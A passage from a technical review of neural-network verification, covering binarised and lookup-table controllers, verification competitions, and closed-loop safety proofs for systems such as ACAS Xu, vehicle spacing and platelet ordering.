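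Even this factor is uncertain, because it rests on one query and the paper's text contradicts its table by stating that neither network with full-precision inputs satisfied the property. The binarised networks also had a higher loss, so they reproduced the original advisories less well. Lazarus and Kochenderfer warn that rounding the inputs can significantly alter the controller's behaviour.

The 8-bit version may not have needed a solver. With both speeds fixed, only three inputs vary, so there are at most 2^24 (about 17 million) input combinations. At ten million evaluations per second, a program could check all of them in under two seconds.

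Lazarus and Kochenderfer also tested digit classifiers, with a limit of 120 seconds per query. For changes of up to 0.1, the binarised network took 0.22 seconds on average and had a verified accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 5.47 seconds and 94.3% for the ordinary network. For changes of up to 0.3, the binarised network took 0.19 seconds and had a verified accuracy of 61.8%, compared with 7.12 seconds and 80.7%. The ordinary network's average times, timeout rates and verified accuracies are identical to those Jia and Rinard quote from Xiao and colleagues, so these figures may describe a different network from the one Lazarus and Kochenderfer trained.

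### Floating-point verifiers in 2026

The results for real-valued networks in these comparisons are now out of date. Since 2020, an annual competition has tested verifiers on shared networks and properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. The main track had 3,373 queries, each with its own time limit.

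The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with splitting each problem into cases. It solved 3,164 queries (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT solved 79% and NeuralSAT 78%.

The largest network, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters but accounted for only 18 queries. Almost a third of the queries concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. A deliberately simple tool, which searches for counterexamples and then tries two forms of bound propagation in turn, solved 46% of all queries. The overall share of queries solved therefore does not measure how well the tools handle large networks. However, the designers of several benchmarks had removed the easiest queries in advance.

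The benchmarks still include ACAS Xu, with 186 queries and a limit of 116 seconds for each. Some of these queries originally took days. The 41 seconds that Lazarus and Kochenderfer measured for an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to how long current tools need.

The competition also includes binarised networks for recognising traffic signs, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. The most accurate, which has some real-valued parameters, recognises 96.5% of German signs. The only fully binary one recognises 81.5%, although its input images are also smaller.

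Verified accuracy has risen sharply for floating-point networks. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained specifically for verification and checked with α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On the photographs that Jia and Rinard used, the best verified accuracy is 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255 and 35.5% for up to 8/255, compared with 30.5% and 22.6% for Jia and Rinard's best binarised networks. Binarised networks may also have benefited from the six years of progress in training between these results. Still, the 2020 finding that binarised networks have comparable verified accuracy no longer holds against the best floating-point networks.

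The floating-point tools are still slow. In these tests, they timed out on between 1.3% and 14.3% of the photographs even with the longer limit, whereas checks on the binarised networks never timed out and took a fraction of a second.

### What "verified" means in each case

The competition also records wrong verdicts and cases where a tool failed to supply a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list one such case for α,β-CROWN, none for Vibecheck or PyRAT, 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum. Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in its handling of counterexamples.

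These numbers are lower limits. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can only reject a proof if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof counts as correct. Two benchmarks address this problem. One contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. The other turns random 3-SAT formulas with known answers into ReLU networks, using gadgets like those in the NP-hardness proofs.

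Rounding makes even some counterexamples ambiguous. The organisers run each one on a fixed software version and accept it without penalty if the output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, but they don't count such a near miss as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on a borderline case can depend on how the software computes the network, while many of the verifiers implicitly rely on exact real arithmetic.

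A proof for a fully binarised network has a more definite meaning, because the formula describes the values that the network computes. The user can also have the proof checked independently. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, and Yang and colleagues note that no fully verified proof checker yet exists for conventional neural network verifiers. Engineers choosing a controller today therefore have to weigh the stronger guarantee for a binarised network against the greater accuracy of a floating-point one.

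## How well binary and low-bit networks control

The accuracy that binarised networks lose on image tasks is a poor predictor of how well they control a machine. Small errors in a controller's commands can add up over many steps, but the controller gets a new observation at each step and can correct them. In tests on simulated robots, binary controllers and those using 2-bit or 3-bit integers mostly performed about as well as floating-point ones, with one clear exception.

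### A controller made of lookup tables

The main evidence on single-bit controllers comes from the Differentiable Weightless Controllers of Kresse and Lampert . "Weightless" means that the network stores tables instead of weights. One of their test tasks is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 observations, such as joint angles and speeds, and six motors. At every step, its controller does the following:

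1. It compares each observation with 63 thresholds, which gives 17 × 63 = 1,071 thermometer bits.
2. A first layer of 1,024 tables reads these bits. Each table reads six of them and outputs one bit.
3. A second layer of 1,026 tables reads the first layer's output in the same way.
4. The controller splits the resulting 1,026 bits into six groups of 171, one for each motor, and counts the true bits in each group.
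5. A stored table converts each count into a motor command.

The thresholds are closest together where observations are most common. They are about 0.09 standard deviations apart near the average, but about 1.4 apart near the ends of the range, which are 10 standard deviations from the average.

If c of a group's n bits are true, the command is

tanh(α·(c/n − ½) + β),

where α and β are trained numbers and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. With α = 2 and β = 0, for example, 120 true bits out of 171 give a command of 0.38. Since there are only 172 possible counts, an engineer can compute every command in advance, and the controller never has to evaluate the formula.

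### Training a circuit with gradients

A training program adjusts each number in a neural network according to its slope, which is how much a small change in that number would affect the result. A circuit has no useful slopes, because a small change either does nothing or flips a bit. Kresse and Lampert therefore use a substitute for slopes from *Differentiable Weightless Neural Networks* (Bacellar, Susskind and colleagues, 2024).

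During training, each table entry is a real number, and its sign determines the output bit. To estimate the effect of one input bit, the program could compare the entry that the table reads when this bit is 1 with the entry that it reads when the bit is 0. This uses only two entries and often gives zero. Bacellar and colleagues use all of them:

estimated slope = sum over all entries k of ±U(k)/(1 + H(k))

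Here U(k) is the entry. The sign is plus if the input bit is 1 in that entry's address and minus if that bit is 0. H(k) is the number of other bits in which the address differs from the one the table read, so more distant entries count for less.

Suppose a two-input table computes AND, with the entry +1 at address 11 and −1 at the other three, and both inputs are 0. Changing only the first input leaves the entry at −1, so the simple comparison gives 0. The full sum also includes half the difference between the entries at 11 and 01, which is ½ × 2 = 1. The positive result gives the training program a signal that the first input can push the output towards 1.

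The program learns the wiring too. Every table input has a score for each bit it could read. It reads the bit with the highest score, but training updates all the scores, so the connection can change. After training, only the final connections remain.

An older method for logic-gate networks trains one weight for every Boolean function that a unit could compute. A six-input table would need 2^64 weights, about 18 quintillion, whereas this method needs 64. Learning the wiring takes the most computation. On Humanoid, a task with 376 observation values, the first layer alone has about 146 million wiring scores, and training took up to 7.7 times as long as for a floating-point network. On the other tasks, it took less than three times as long.

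*WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026), which proposes a rival method, calls the slope estimate inaccurate and reports unstable training in deep networks. That may matter little for these controllers, which have only two layers, and one layer was enough on most tasks.

### Returns on five simulated robots

Kresse and Lampert tested the controllers on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained them with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which two other networks, the critics, estimate how much reward an action will eventually bring. The finished controller runs without the critics, so they can use floating-point numbers.

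For each task, they trained ten models for a million steps each and ran every model 1,000 times. The return is the total reward in a run, which depends largely on how fast the robot moves forward. The table shows the median model's return, with the range for the middle half of the models in brackets, both in thousands.

| Task | Floating point | 2-bit or 3-bit integers | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
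| Ant | 5.6 (4.3–5.8) | 4.7 (3.9–4.9) | 5.7 (5.5–5.9) |
| HalfCheetah | 11.5 (10.1–11.9) | 10.5 (9.6–11.0) | 7.5 (7.1–7.9) |
| Hopper | 2.8 (2.1–3.3) | 1.9 (1.1–3.3) | 3.1 (2.8–3.4) |
| Humanoid | 6.2 (6.0–6.7) | 6.0 (5.8–6.1) | 6.1 (5.8–6.6) |
| Walker2d | 5.0 (4.7–5.2) | 4.7 (4.4–5.0) | 5.0 (4.5–5.2) |

On four tasks, the lookup tables match the floating-point policies, although a modest difference could go undetected with ten models and such wide ranges. On HalfCheetah, their return is about a third lower because the robot still runs, but more slowly.

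The likely cause is that the circuit is too small for this task. The return on this task rose steadily as Kresse and Lampert added tables, while returns on the other tasks barely changed beyond a few hundred tables per layer. With 16,384 tables per layer and 255 thresholds per observation, the median return reached 10.3 thousand, close to the integer policies and about 10% below floating point. At this size, learning the wiring between the two layers would have required 1.6 billion scores, so they connected the layers at random.

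How closely the lookup tables match floating-point policies also depends on the training algorithm. With two other common algorithms, DDPG and PPO, the lookup tables did better than floating-point policies on some tasks and worse on others. On Walker2d with PPO, for example, they reached a return of about 1,300, compared with about 2,400 for floating point. Most of these returns, for both kinds of network, are far below those with soft actor-critic, so they are weak evidence about the best controllers of either kind.

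### Policies with two or three bits

The integer policies in the table come from *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025). Training applies the same rounding as the finished controller but computes gradients as if there were no rounding. For each task, Kresse and Lampert looked for the smallest network that still matched a floating-point policy. They first reduced the bits per weight and activation, then the number of neurons, and finally the bits per observation.

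| Task | Neurons per hidden layer | Bits per weight and activation | Bits per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 64 | 2 | 3 |
| HalfCheetah | 256 | 3 | 8 |
| Hopper | 16 | 2 | 6 |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Walker2d | 128 | 2 | 3 |

Their definition of a match is generous. A network passes if its mean return is no more than one standard deviation below the floating-point mean. For Hopper, that mean is 2,700 and the standard deviation is 700, so a mean of 2,000 is enough. The chosen Hopper network has a median return about a third below floating point. Because the search stops at the smallest network that passes, it tends to pick networks near the limit. A designer who can use a few more bits or neurons may lose less return.

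Precision matters most at the input. When a policy with every part at low precision underperformed, the low precision of the observations was usually the main cause, probably because coarse rounding gives the network the same input for different situations. Later layers spread the information over many neurons and tolerate rounding better.

Other researchers found that controllers need more bits. According to Kresse and Lampert, Krishnan and colleagues reported large losses on HalfCheetah and Walker2d at four to five bits, and Lu and colleagues found 8-bit policies worse than floating-point ones. Gil and colleagues could reduce the weights to four bits but not to three on a real inverted pendulum. They rounded the weights after training, while Kresse and Lampert trained with rounding from the start. Krishnan and colleagues introduced rounding halfway through a much longer training run. These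 differences prevent a direct comparison, but they suggest that the number of bits a controller needs depends on its training as well as the task.

### Speed, energy and noise

Both kinds of controller suit an FPGA, a chip whose configurable logic often consists of six-input lookup tables. On a small FPGA, the lookup-table controllers take 20 to 30 nanoseconds and use about 2 nanojoules per action. The integer policies take 0.2 to 243 microseconds and use between about 30 and 40,000 times as much energy. The energy figures are estimates from design software, not measurements.

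These figures leave out the conversion of sensor readings into bits, which can take up more of the chip than the controller itself. A Humanoid controller with 256 tables per layer occupies about 900 of the chip's lookup tables without the conversion and 6,500 with it, for 12-bit sensors. It still uses less than 2 nanojoules per action.

Kresse and Lampert also added random noise to the observations, with a standard deviation of up to half that of the observations. Both kinds of low-precision policy generally performed as well as the floating-point policies or better. The only exception was on Humanoid, where the lookup-table controllers with 256 tables per layer did worse. Rounding may help the low-precision policies by filtering out small disturbances. The test measures average performance under random noise, whereas a robustness proof has to cover the worst disturbance within a limit.

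### The size of the formula

Two layers of 1,024 tables, with at most 64 clauses per table, take at most about 131,000 clauses. For HalfCheetah, the thermometer codes add about 1,000. Encoding the claim that one motor command exceeds a mid-range limit means requiring at least 86 of 171 bits to be true, which adds about 59,000 clauses with a sequential counter. The total is at most about 191,000 clauses, roughly as many as four 8-bit neurons with 50 inputs each would need.

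On the four easier tasks, tables with two inputs gave similar returns to tables with six, and they allow smaller formulas. 2,048 two-input tables take at most 8,192 clauses. On HalfCheetah, the wide circuit with the higher return needs up to 2.1 million clauses. The 3-bit policy with a similar return performs over 70,000 multiplications, and if each requires one ten-bit addition, its formula has about 10 million clauses. By the same estimate, the 2-bit Hopper policy, which has a few hundred weights, needs tens of thousands of clauses.

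Even a formula of this size can be hard to solve. The German Credit classifiers with 450 gates, most of which the solver could not verify in eight hours, need at most 3,600 clauses for both copies of their gates. Several features of the controllers could cause similar trouble:

- A solver can often deduce a table's output only once it knows all six inputs. In a binarised neuron with a low threshold, a few inputs may be enough.
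- Each output bit depends on up to 36 thermometer bits, many of which also affect other outputs, so the solver cannot treat the outputs separately.
- The count in the HalfCheetah example settles nothing until the solver knows at least 86 of the 171 bits.
- Seventeen observations with 64 levels each have 2^102 combinations. A property that covers a wide range of situations leaves many of them open.

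Training might make the circuits easier to verify, as it did for binarised networks. Bacellar and colleagues describe a penalty on tables whose output changes too easily when one input changes. They use it to stop the network from memorising its training data, but it should also let more rows of a table share a clause. It is not yet known whether this speeds up a solver.

### High returns and safety

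Both papers report average returns over simulated runs, but neither proves anything about how its controllers behave. Two controllers with the same average return can differ in how often they fail badly.

Later work does verify lookup-table controllers together with the system they control. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) examined nine of them. Five keep a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, three dock a spacecraft, and one steers a car around obstacles. These systems have two to four state variables and are much simpler than the MuJoCo robots. The thresholds divide the possible states into boxes within which the command is constant, so the verification step computes where the system can go from each box instead of translating the circuit into a SAT formula.

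Only one of the nine controllers, a docking controller, passed unchanged. The other eight passed after Kresse and colleagues used a constraint solver, CP-SAT, to choose new commands for some of the boxes. Before these repairs, the five distance-keeping controllers collided in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. Afterwards they had no collisions, and their mean return rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because collisions carry a large penalty. The docking controllers' returns stayed the same or rose slightly.

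The controller that steers around obstacles had completed 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. This may be a rare fault that the simulations missed, or a false alarm, because the method overestimates where the car can go. Changing the steering in 39 boxes was enough for the controller to pass the analysis.

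## Verifying the network together with the system it controls

Kresse and colleagues needed a model of the cars and the spacecraft, as well as the circuits, to find and repair the faults in their lookup-table controllers. A proof about the circuits alone would not have been enough, because the same command can be safe in one system and dangerous in another. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate over a long run.

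### A loop with sixteen states

Suppose the controlled system, which engineers call the plant, is a water tank that overflows at level 15. The level is a whole number from 0 to 15, stored in four bits. At each step, the controller either drains the tank, lowering the level by 3, or fills it, raising the level by 2 (but never above 15). The controller is a single logic gate. It drains the tank when the highest bit is 1 and the next bit is 0 (levels 8 to 11), and fills it at all other levels. The level starts between 4 and 7.

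One way to verify this loop is to unroll it, writing k steps into a single formula:

Start(x0) AND Step(x0, x1) AND … AND Step(x(k−1), xk) AND (x1 = 15 OR … OR xk = 15)

Each "Step" contains the clauses for the gate and for the change in level. A satisfying assignment is a complete run that ends in an overflow. The formula for this tank has no satisfying assignment for any k. If the level could start at 12, the controller would fill the tank to 14 and then to 15. This run takes two steps, so it would satisfy the formula with k = 2 but not the one with k = 1.

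Bounded model checking normally proves safety only for the first k steps. In a finite system, a large enough k covers every reachable state. The shortest run to a state never visits any state twice, so 15 steps are enough for a system with 16 states. For a plant with three 32-bit state variables, the same argument gives a bound of about 2^96 steps.

The alternative is to find an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that includes every starting state, excludes every unsafe state, and contains every state reachable in one step from any of its members. Such a set proves safety for all time. Checking it is easy and takes only one copy of the controller, but someone has to find the set first. For the tank, "the level is at most 11" is an inductive invariant, because levels 0 to 7 lead to levels 2 to 9, and levels 8 to 11 lead to levels 5 to 8. The larger set "the level is below 15" is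 not, because it includes level 13, where the controller would fill the tank and make it overflow, even though the level never reaches 13.

The gate violates a sensible open-loop property, "drain whenever the level is 12 or more", but the tank never overflows. If filling raised the level by 5 instead of 2, the same gate would fill the tank from 7 to 12 and then overflow it. Any proof about the gate alone applies equally to both tanks, so it cannot establish whether either one overflows.

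### From bits to a continuous plant

The level in a real tank takes continuous values rather than four-bit ones, and it changes between control steps. *Automated formal synthesis of provably safe digital controllers for continuous plants* describes how to use bounded model checking for a plant that follows linear differential equations and has a conventional digital controller. A program proposes a controller that stabilises the plant. The model checker then accounts for the controller's finite-precision arithmetic as it searches for starting states from which the controller is unsafe, and it returns any counterexample to the first program.

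When the controller is a neural network, every unrolled step contains a copy of the whole network. An 8-bit ACAS Xu network needs about 13 million clauses by the earlier estimate, so a one-minute encounter with one advisory per second would need about 780 million.

### Rounding the state instead of translating the network

Bak and Tran avoided this problem in their study of ACAS Xu without translating the networks into formulas. They kept the networks in 32-bit floating point and placed a step in front of them that rounds their inputs. Each network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so a verifier can run it on all of them. Jia and Rinard had already used this idea for open-loop properties.

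Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft state from which the system computes the networks' inputs. The state consists of the ownship's position relative to the intruder, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. A grid divides these values into cells, and every state in a cell gives the networks the same input.

In the plant model, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, and the ownship turns at the advised rate for one second at a time. At a constant turn rate, the positions and velocities after one second are an invertible linear function of the current ones, so the states that lead into a polytope (a shape with flat sides) also form a polytope. The polytopes have eight dimensions because each aircraft has two position and two velocity coordinates.

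The search runs backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all collision states into cells. Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin and flying east, with the ownship less than 500 feet away.
2. For each cell and each advisory that could have led to it, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Find the grid cells that this earlier set overlaps and run the networks on each of them. Keep only the cells in which a network gives the assumed advisory.
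4. If the aircraft in one of the remaining cells are more than 60,760 feet apart, they are outside the system's operating range, which makes the cell a valid starting point. The search has found a path to a collision. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with the remaining cells.

If no cells remain on any branch, the rounded system is safe. Searching backwards saves work because collisions make up a tiny part of the state space. Bak and Tran's coarsest grid, with cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, divides the operating range into about 1.5 billion cells, but collision states fill only 126,720 of them. Each of these has ten variants, because there are five possible previous advisories and the aircraft may either stay at the same altitude or converge vertically, for a total of 1,267,200 cases.

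### Collisions and a limited proof

On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a path to a collision in under a minute. Bak and Tran then ran the original networks from the same starting points without any rounding, and the aircraft still collided. They describe four such encounters in detail:

| Ownship's speed | Intruder's speed | Course of the encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 140 feet per second | 1,113 feet per second | The ownship turns as soon as the intruder comes into range, but is too slow to get away |
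| 114 feet per second | 1,100 feet per second | The ownship is already clear of the intruder's path, and the networks turn it back |
| 964 feet per second | 1,198 feet per second | The ownship keeps turning right in the final seconds, and the aircraft pass 498.5 feet apart |
| 111 feet per second | 390 feet per second | The advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the collision |

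In the last encounter, the switch happens just as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they are far apart as network inputs. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision. For the first encounter, they suggest giving the system a longer range or adding a "do not turn" advisory.

When a collision in the rounded system does not occur in the original one, Bak and Tran halve one of the three cell sizes and search again, which is how they found the encounter at 964 feet per second. They prove that this process eventually either finds a collision in the original system or proves safety, but only for a rounded system. The main idea is that if a small ball of starting states leads to collisions under the same advisories, those collision states fill a region with some volume. Once the grid is fine enough, a whole cell fits inside that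 region, and any path traced back from that cell leads to a real collision.

Bak and Tran obtained such a proof for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, less than a fifth of the full range. The search used cells of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, and covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes.

Their favourable assumptions make the collisions more convincing but weaken the proof, since in practice sensors can be wrong, an intruder may turn and a pilot may react late. The model also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second, so they could collide between checks. Bak and Tran say standard methods could cover the gaps by enlarging the sets.

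They also compared the search with random simulation, running 150 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude. About one in 88,000 ended in a collision. In all of these collisions, the ownship was flying at 452 feet per second or less and the intruder at 928 or more. The backward search found same-altitude collisions outside these ranges, with an ownship at 882 feet per second and with an intruder at 390. When the aircraft converged vertically, simulation found only about one collision in 21 million encounters.

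Designers often assess a collision-avoidance system by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without it. The second encounter in the table shows a weakness of this measure, because a system can prevent many collisions and still cause a few new ones.

### Any architecture, but few inputs

The verifier only runs the network, so the network's depth, layer types and number format make no difference, and graphics processors can evaluate many cells at once. A floating-point network whose inputs are first rounded has a finite table of outputs, just as a Boolean network does.

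The proof applies to the deployed aircraft only if its computer gives the same advisory for every cell as the verifier's computer did. Another processor could order two nearly equal scores differently. Bak and Tran also calculate the aircraft's motion with floating-point software, so their method runs the network exactly as implemented but is less exact about the aircraft's motion.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that such methods analyse only a surrogate for the real system. This is true if the manufacturer removes the rounding step after the proof, but if the step stays in the product, the rounded system is the real one. The controller may then perform slightly worse, because it cannot distinguish between states in the same cell. Bak and Tran expect this loss to be small in most cases but do not measure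 it. Lookup-table controllers with thermometer inputs include the rounding from the start, so their measured returns already reflect any such loss.

Verification is also faster. An earlier analysis of a similar but smaller collision-avoidance system took 227 processor-hours for one fixed pair of aircraft speeds. For the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved their rounded system safe in 61 seconds, or about two processor-hours on their server. However, the earlier analysis could allow for sensor errors and pilot delay, while Bak and Tran's does not.

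The method becomes impractical when the state has many variables. HalfCheetah, the simulated runner from the previous section, has 17 observations. Dividing each into only ten levels gives 10^17 cells, and running a network on all of them at ten million evaluations per second would take over 300 years. A backward search might avoid many of these cells, but it would need a way to reverse the motion of a jointed body that hits the ground.

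### Plants that are finite already

Some decision problems already have a finite number of states, so they need no grid. Gross (2026) uses the tool COOL-MC to verify a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire after about five days. The state consists of the day of the week, the pending order and the number of units at each age, all small whole numbers. Demand is random, with known probabilities. The policy is a neural network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons that decides how many units to order.

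The tool starts from the initial state and runs the network to get its order. It adds every state the day's demand could lead to, with its probability, and repeats both steps for each new state. Because the policy fixes every order, chance alone determines what happens next. The result is a Markov chain, a list of states with the probabilities of moving between them. The model checker Storm then calculates how likely an event is.

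The full model has 1,684,220 states, but the chain for running out of stock has only 5,209. Gross found a 2.9% probability of running out within 200 steps (100 days, at two steps per day). In about half of these cases, the stock had never dropped below five units beforehand, so staff would have had no warning.

Storm could still calculate an optimal policy from the full model, and that policy runs out with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion. The trained policy is therefore much riskier than necessary. When a problem is too large for the full calculation, it may still be possible to check only the states that the trained policy reaches.

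As in Bak and Tran's method, the number of states matters but the architecture does not. A larger stock or finer age groups would add states. The method also requires a discrete set of actions, and the probabilities depend on the demand model, which Gross based on figures from one Dutch region and cut off at 20 units per day.

### Following a set of states forwards

Most closed-loop tools for continuous plants calculate reachable sets rather than rounding the state or listing individual states. A reachable set contains every state the system can be in at a given time. At each control step, the tool bounds the network's commands over the whole current set. It then uses the plant's differential equations to bound the motion until the next step. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

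The sets are usually larger than necessary, and Marzari and colleagues note that the excess grows with the length of the run. If each step made the set 1% too wide and the errors multiplied, the set would be 1.6 times its correct width after 50 steps and 145 times its correct width after 500. As with bound propagation, splitting the starting set reduces the excess but takes longer.

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, compares these tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on twelve benchmarks. CORA encloses states in shapes defined by polynomials. CROWN-Reach combines the bound propagation of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models (polynomials with an error margin) for the plant. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes. The table gives the time each tool needed for a proof on seven of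 the tasks. A dash means the report lists no result.

| Task | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping a safe distance | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | – | Not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | Undecided | 67 s | – | 825 s |
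| Quadrotor reaching and holding an altitude | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | Undecided |
| Pole balancing on a cart | 10 s | 227 s, smaller starting set | Undecided | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Undecided | – | – | Undecided |

Training affects verification here too, as it did for binarised networks. The robot's robust controller was trained on sets of states instead of single states. It is the same size as the standard controller, but CORA verified it about 180 times faster.

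No tool proved the cart-pole task for the full starting set. CORA succeeded after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this task is hard because of its short control period of 0.02 seconds, which means the tools have to handle 500 steps. They attribute the docking failures to the safety condition, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance.

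On a simple aeroplane model, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach also each found a real violation, a run that leaves the safe range. CORA looks for violations by simulation, then confirms them with a reachable set because rounding errors could affect the simulation.

Small differences in the model can change the verification result. Three tools proved that a controller brings a single pendulum into its safe range in time. They modelled the controller as updating its command every 0.05 seconds, as the task specifies. Another tool, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and in that model the pendulum reaches the safe range too late.

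A task based on a vertical version of the collision-avoidance system has a similar limitation. The pilot may choose among several accelerations after an advisory, and the specification requires safety for all choices. The tools instead checked fixed rules, such as always taking the middle value or the one that brings the aircraft closer together, and a proof for one rule does not cover every sequence of choices.

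The controllers in the competition have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs. They are far smaller than the largest networks that open-loop tools can handle. The longest period covered by any successful proof is 20 seconds. The set of solved tasks has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach has become two to four times faster on several of them.

### Proving safety for unlimited time

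A car's cruise control should be safe on a journey of any length, so verifying twenty seconds of driving is not enough. Teuber and colleagues therefore use an inductive invariant, as in the tank example, but for a continuous plant. They work in differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for programs that combine discrete decisions with differential equations. A proof in this logic can cover any number of control steps.

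An engineer first writes a control envelope, a rule defining which commands are safe in each situation, and proves without reference to a neural network that any controller that follows it is safe forever. For a car approaching another that drives at constant speed, for example, the envelope always allows full braking and allows other commands if enough distance remains.

For example, suppose the car is closing the gap at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres, and the invariant is that the gap always exceeds the current braking distance. If the controller decides once per second and the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 11 metres before the next decision. The closing speed is then 12 metres per second, and braking takes another 14.4 metres. The envelope can therefore allow this acceleration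 only if the gap is more than 25.4 metres.

The remaining step is to check that the network's command obeys the envelope in every state that satisfies the invariant. This is an open-loop query, but if the check succeeds, the closed loop is safe for all time because the envelope, unlike an arbitrary open-loop property, comes with a proof about the plant.

Ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but formulas for braking distance contain squared terms. Teuber and colleagues replace the curved boundaries with linear approximations and pass the resulting queries to the verifier nnenum. The approximations can produce false counterexamples, so for each counterexample their tool finds the surrounding region in which the ReLU network is linear and checks the original condition there with an SMT solver. Within that region, the solver only has to handle the network's few inputs rather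 than its hundreds of neurons.

They applied the method to the vertical collision-avoidance networks, which have 270 ReLU neurons each. The intruder flew level, and the other inputs could take any value in their full ranges. Each of the nine previous advisories has its own network, and they checked all but the one for "clear of conflict".

| Previous advisory | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 hours |
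| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 hours |
| Six advisories to climb or descend | Unsafe, with 5,259 to 49,428 counterexample regions each | 3.7 to 5.5 hours |

In one counterexample, the network changes the advisory from climb to descend, and the aircraft collide six seconds later. The straight-line approximation alone could not prove the "do not climb" network safe, because it produced false counterexamples that the SMT solver had to rule out.

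The two positive results do not show that the whole system is safe. Each advisory determines which network runs next, so an invariant for the system requires all the networks to obey the envelope. A less exhaustive check with climbing or descending intruders also produced counterexamples for the two networks that had passed.

Teuber and colleagues also tested a network that steers an airship in wind. The network performed very well on average, but their method proved it unsafe in large parts of its input range, where only unlikely gusts would cause a failure.

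The main obstacle is finding the envelope and proving it safe, which is easier for well-studied problems such as braking and collision avoidance. Network size is another limit, since the largest network Teuber and colleagues have verified has 270 ReLU neurons.

### Plant, time horizon and arithmetic

The four approaches make different assumptions:

| Method | Plant | Time covered | Network's arithmetic |
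|---|---|---|---|
| Bak and Tran | Linear motion during each second, no noise or delay | Whole encounters, with collision checks once per second | As executed, after rounding the state |
| COOL-MC | Finite states with known probabilities | 200 steps in the main results | As executed |
| ARCH-COMP tools | Differential equations, in some tasks with bounded disturbances | At most 20 seconds in the successful proofs | Real numbers |
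| Teuber and colleagues | Differential equations with a proven envelope | Unlimited | Real numbers |

The methods that run the network account for its actual arithmetic, but only work for plants with few states or a small grid. The others handle more complicated plants by using the real-number model. *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* criticises current reachability analysis for assuming real-number arithmetic when embedded controllers often use fixed-point numbers.

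All four also depend on the model of the plant. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, warn that a modelling error can allow a faulty controller to be proved safe. A safety claim covers every run of the model, so if a mistake in the equations excludes all dangerous runs, the claim is trivially true. Selvaraj and colleagues study two kinds of modelling error and prove that, under certain conditions, neither can cause a faulty controller to be proved safe.

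*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends the envelope method to finite precision. It models control as a game in which one player chooses the commands and an opponent disturbs the sensor readings, the network's calculation and the commands that reach the plant. The controller must stay safe whatever the opponent does within set limits, and rounding errors count as moves by the opponent.

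In the braking example, suppose the measured gap can be wrong by 0.5 metres and the acceleration by 0.1 metres per second squared. The required gap then rises from 25.4 to about 26.2 metres. Single-precision rounding errors would usually be much smaller than this, so allowing for them would add little to the required gap. The guarantee proved for real-number arithmetic then also holds for the deployed network, but only if someone can prove that the network's rounding errors stay within the limits.

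## Guarantees that fail when the arithmetic changes

A proof about the real-number model holds for the deployed network only if rounding cannot push an output across the limit the property sets. Most verifiers do not check this. Researchers have found false guarantees for quantised networks, where rounding is coarse, and for floating-point networks, where it is very fine.

### One classifier at five bit-widths

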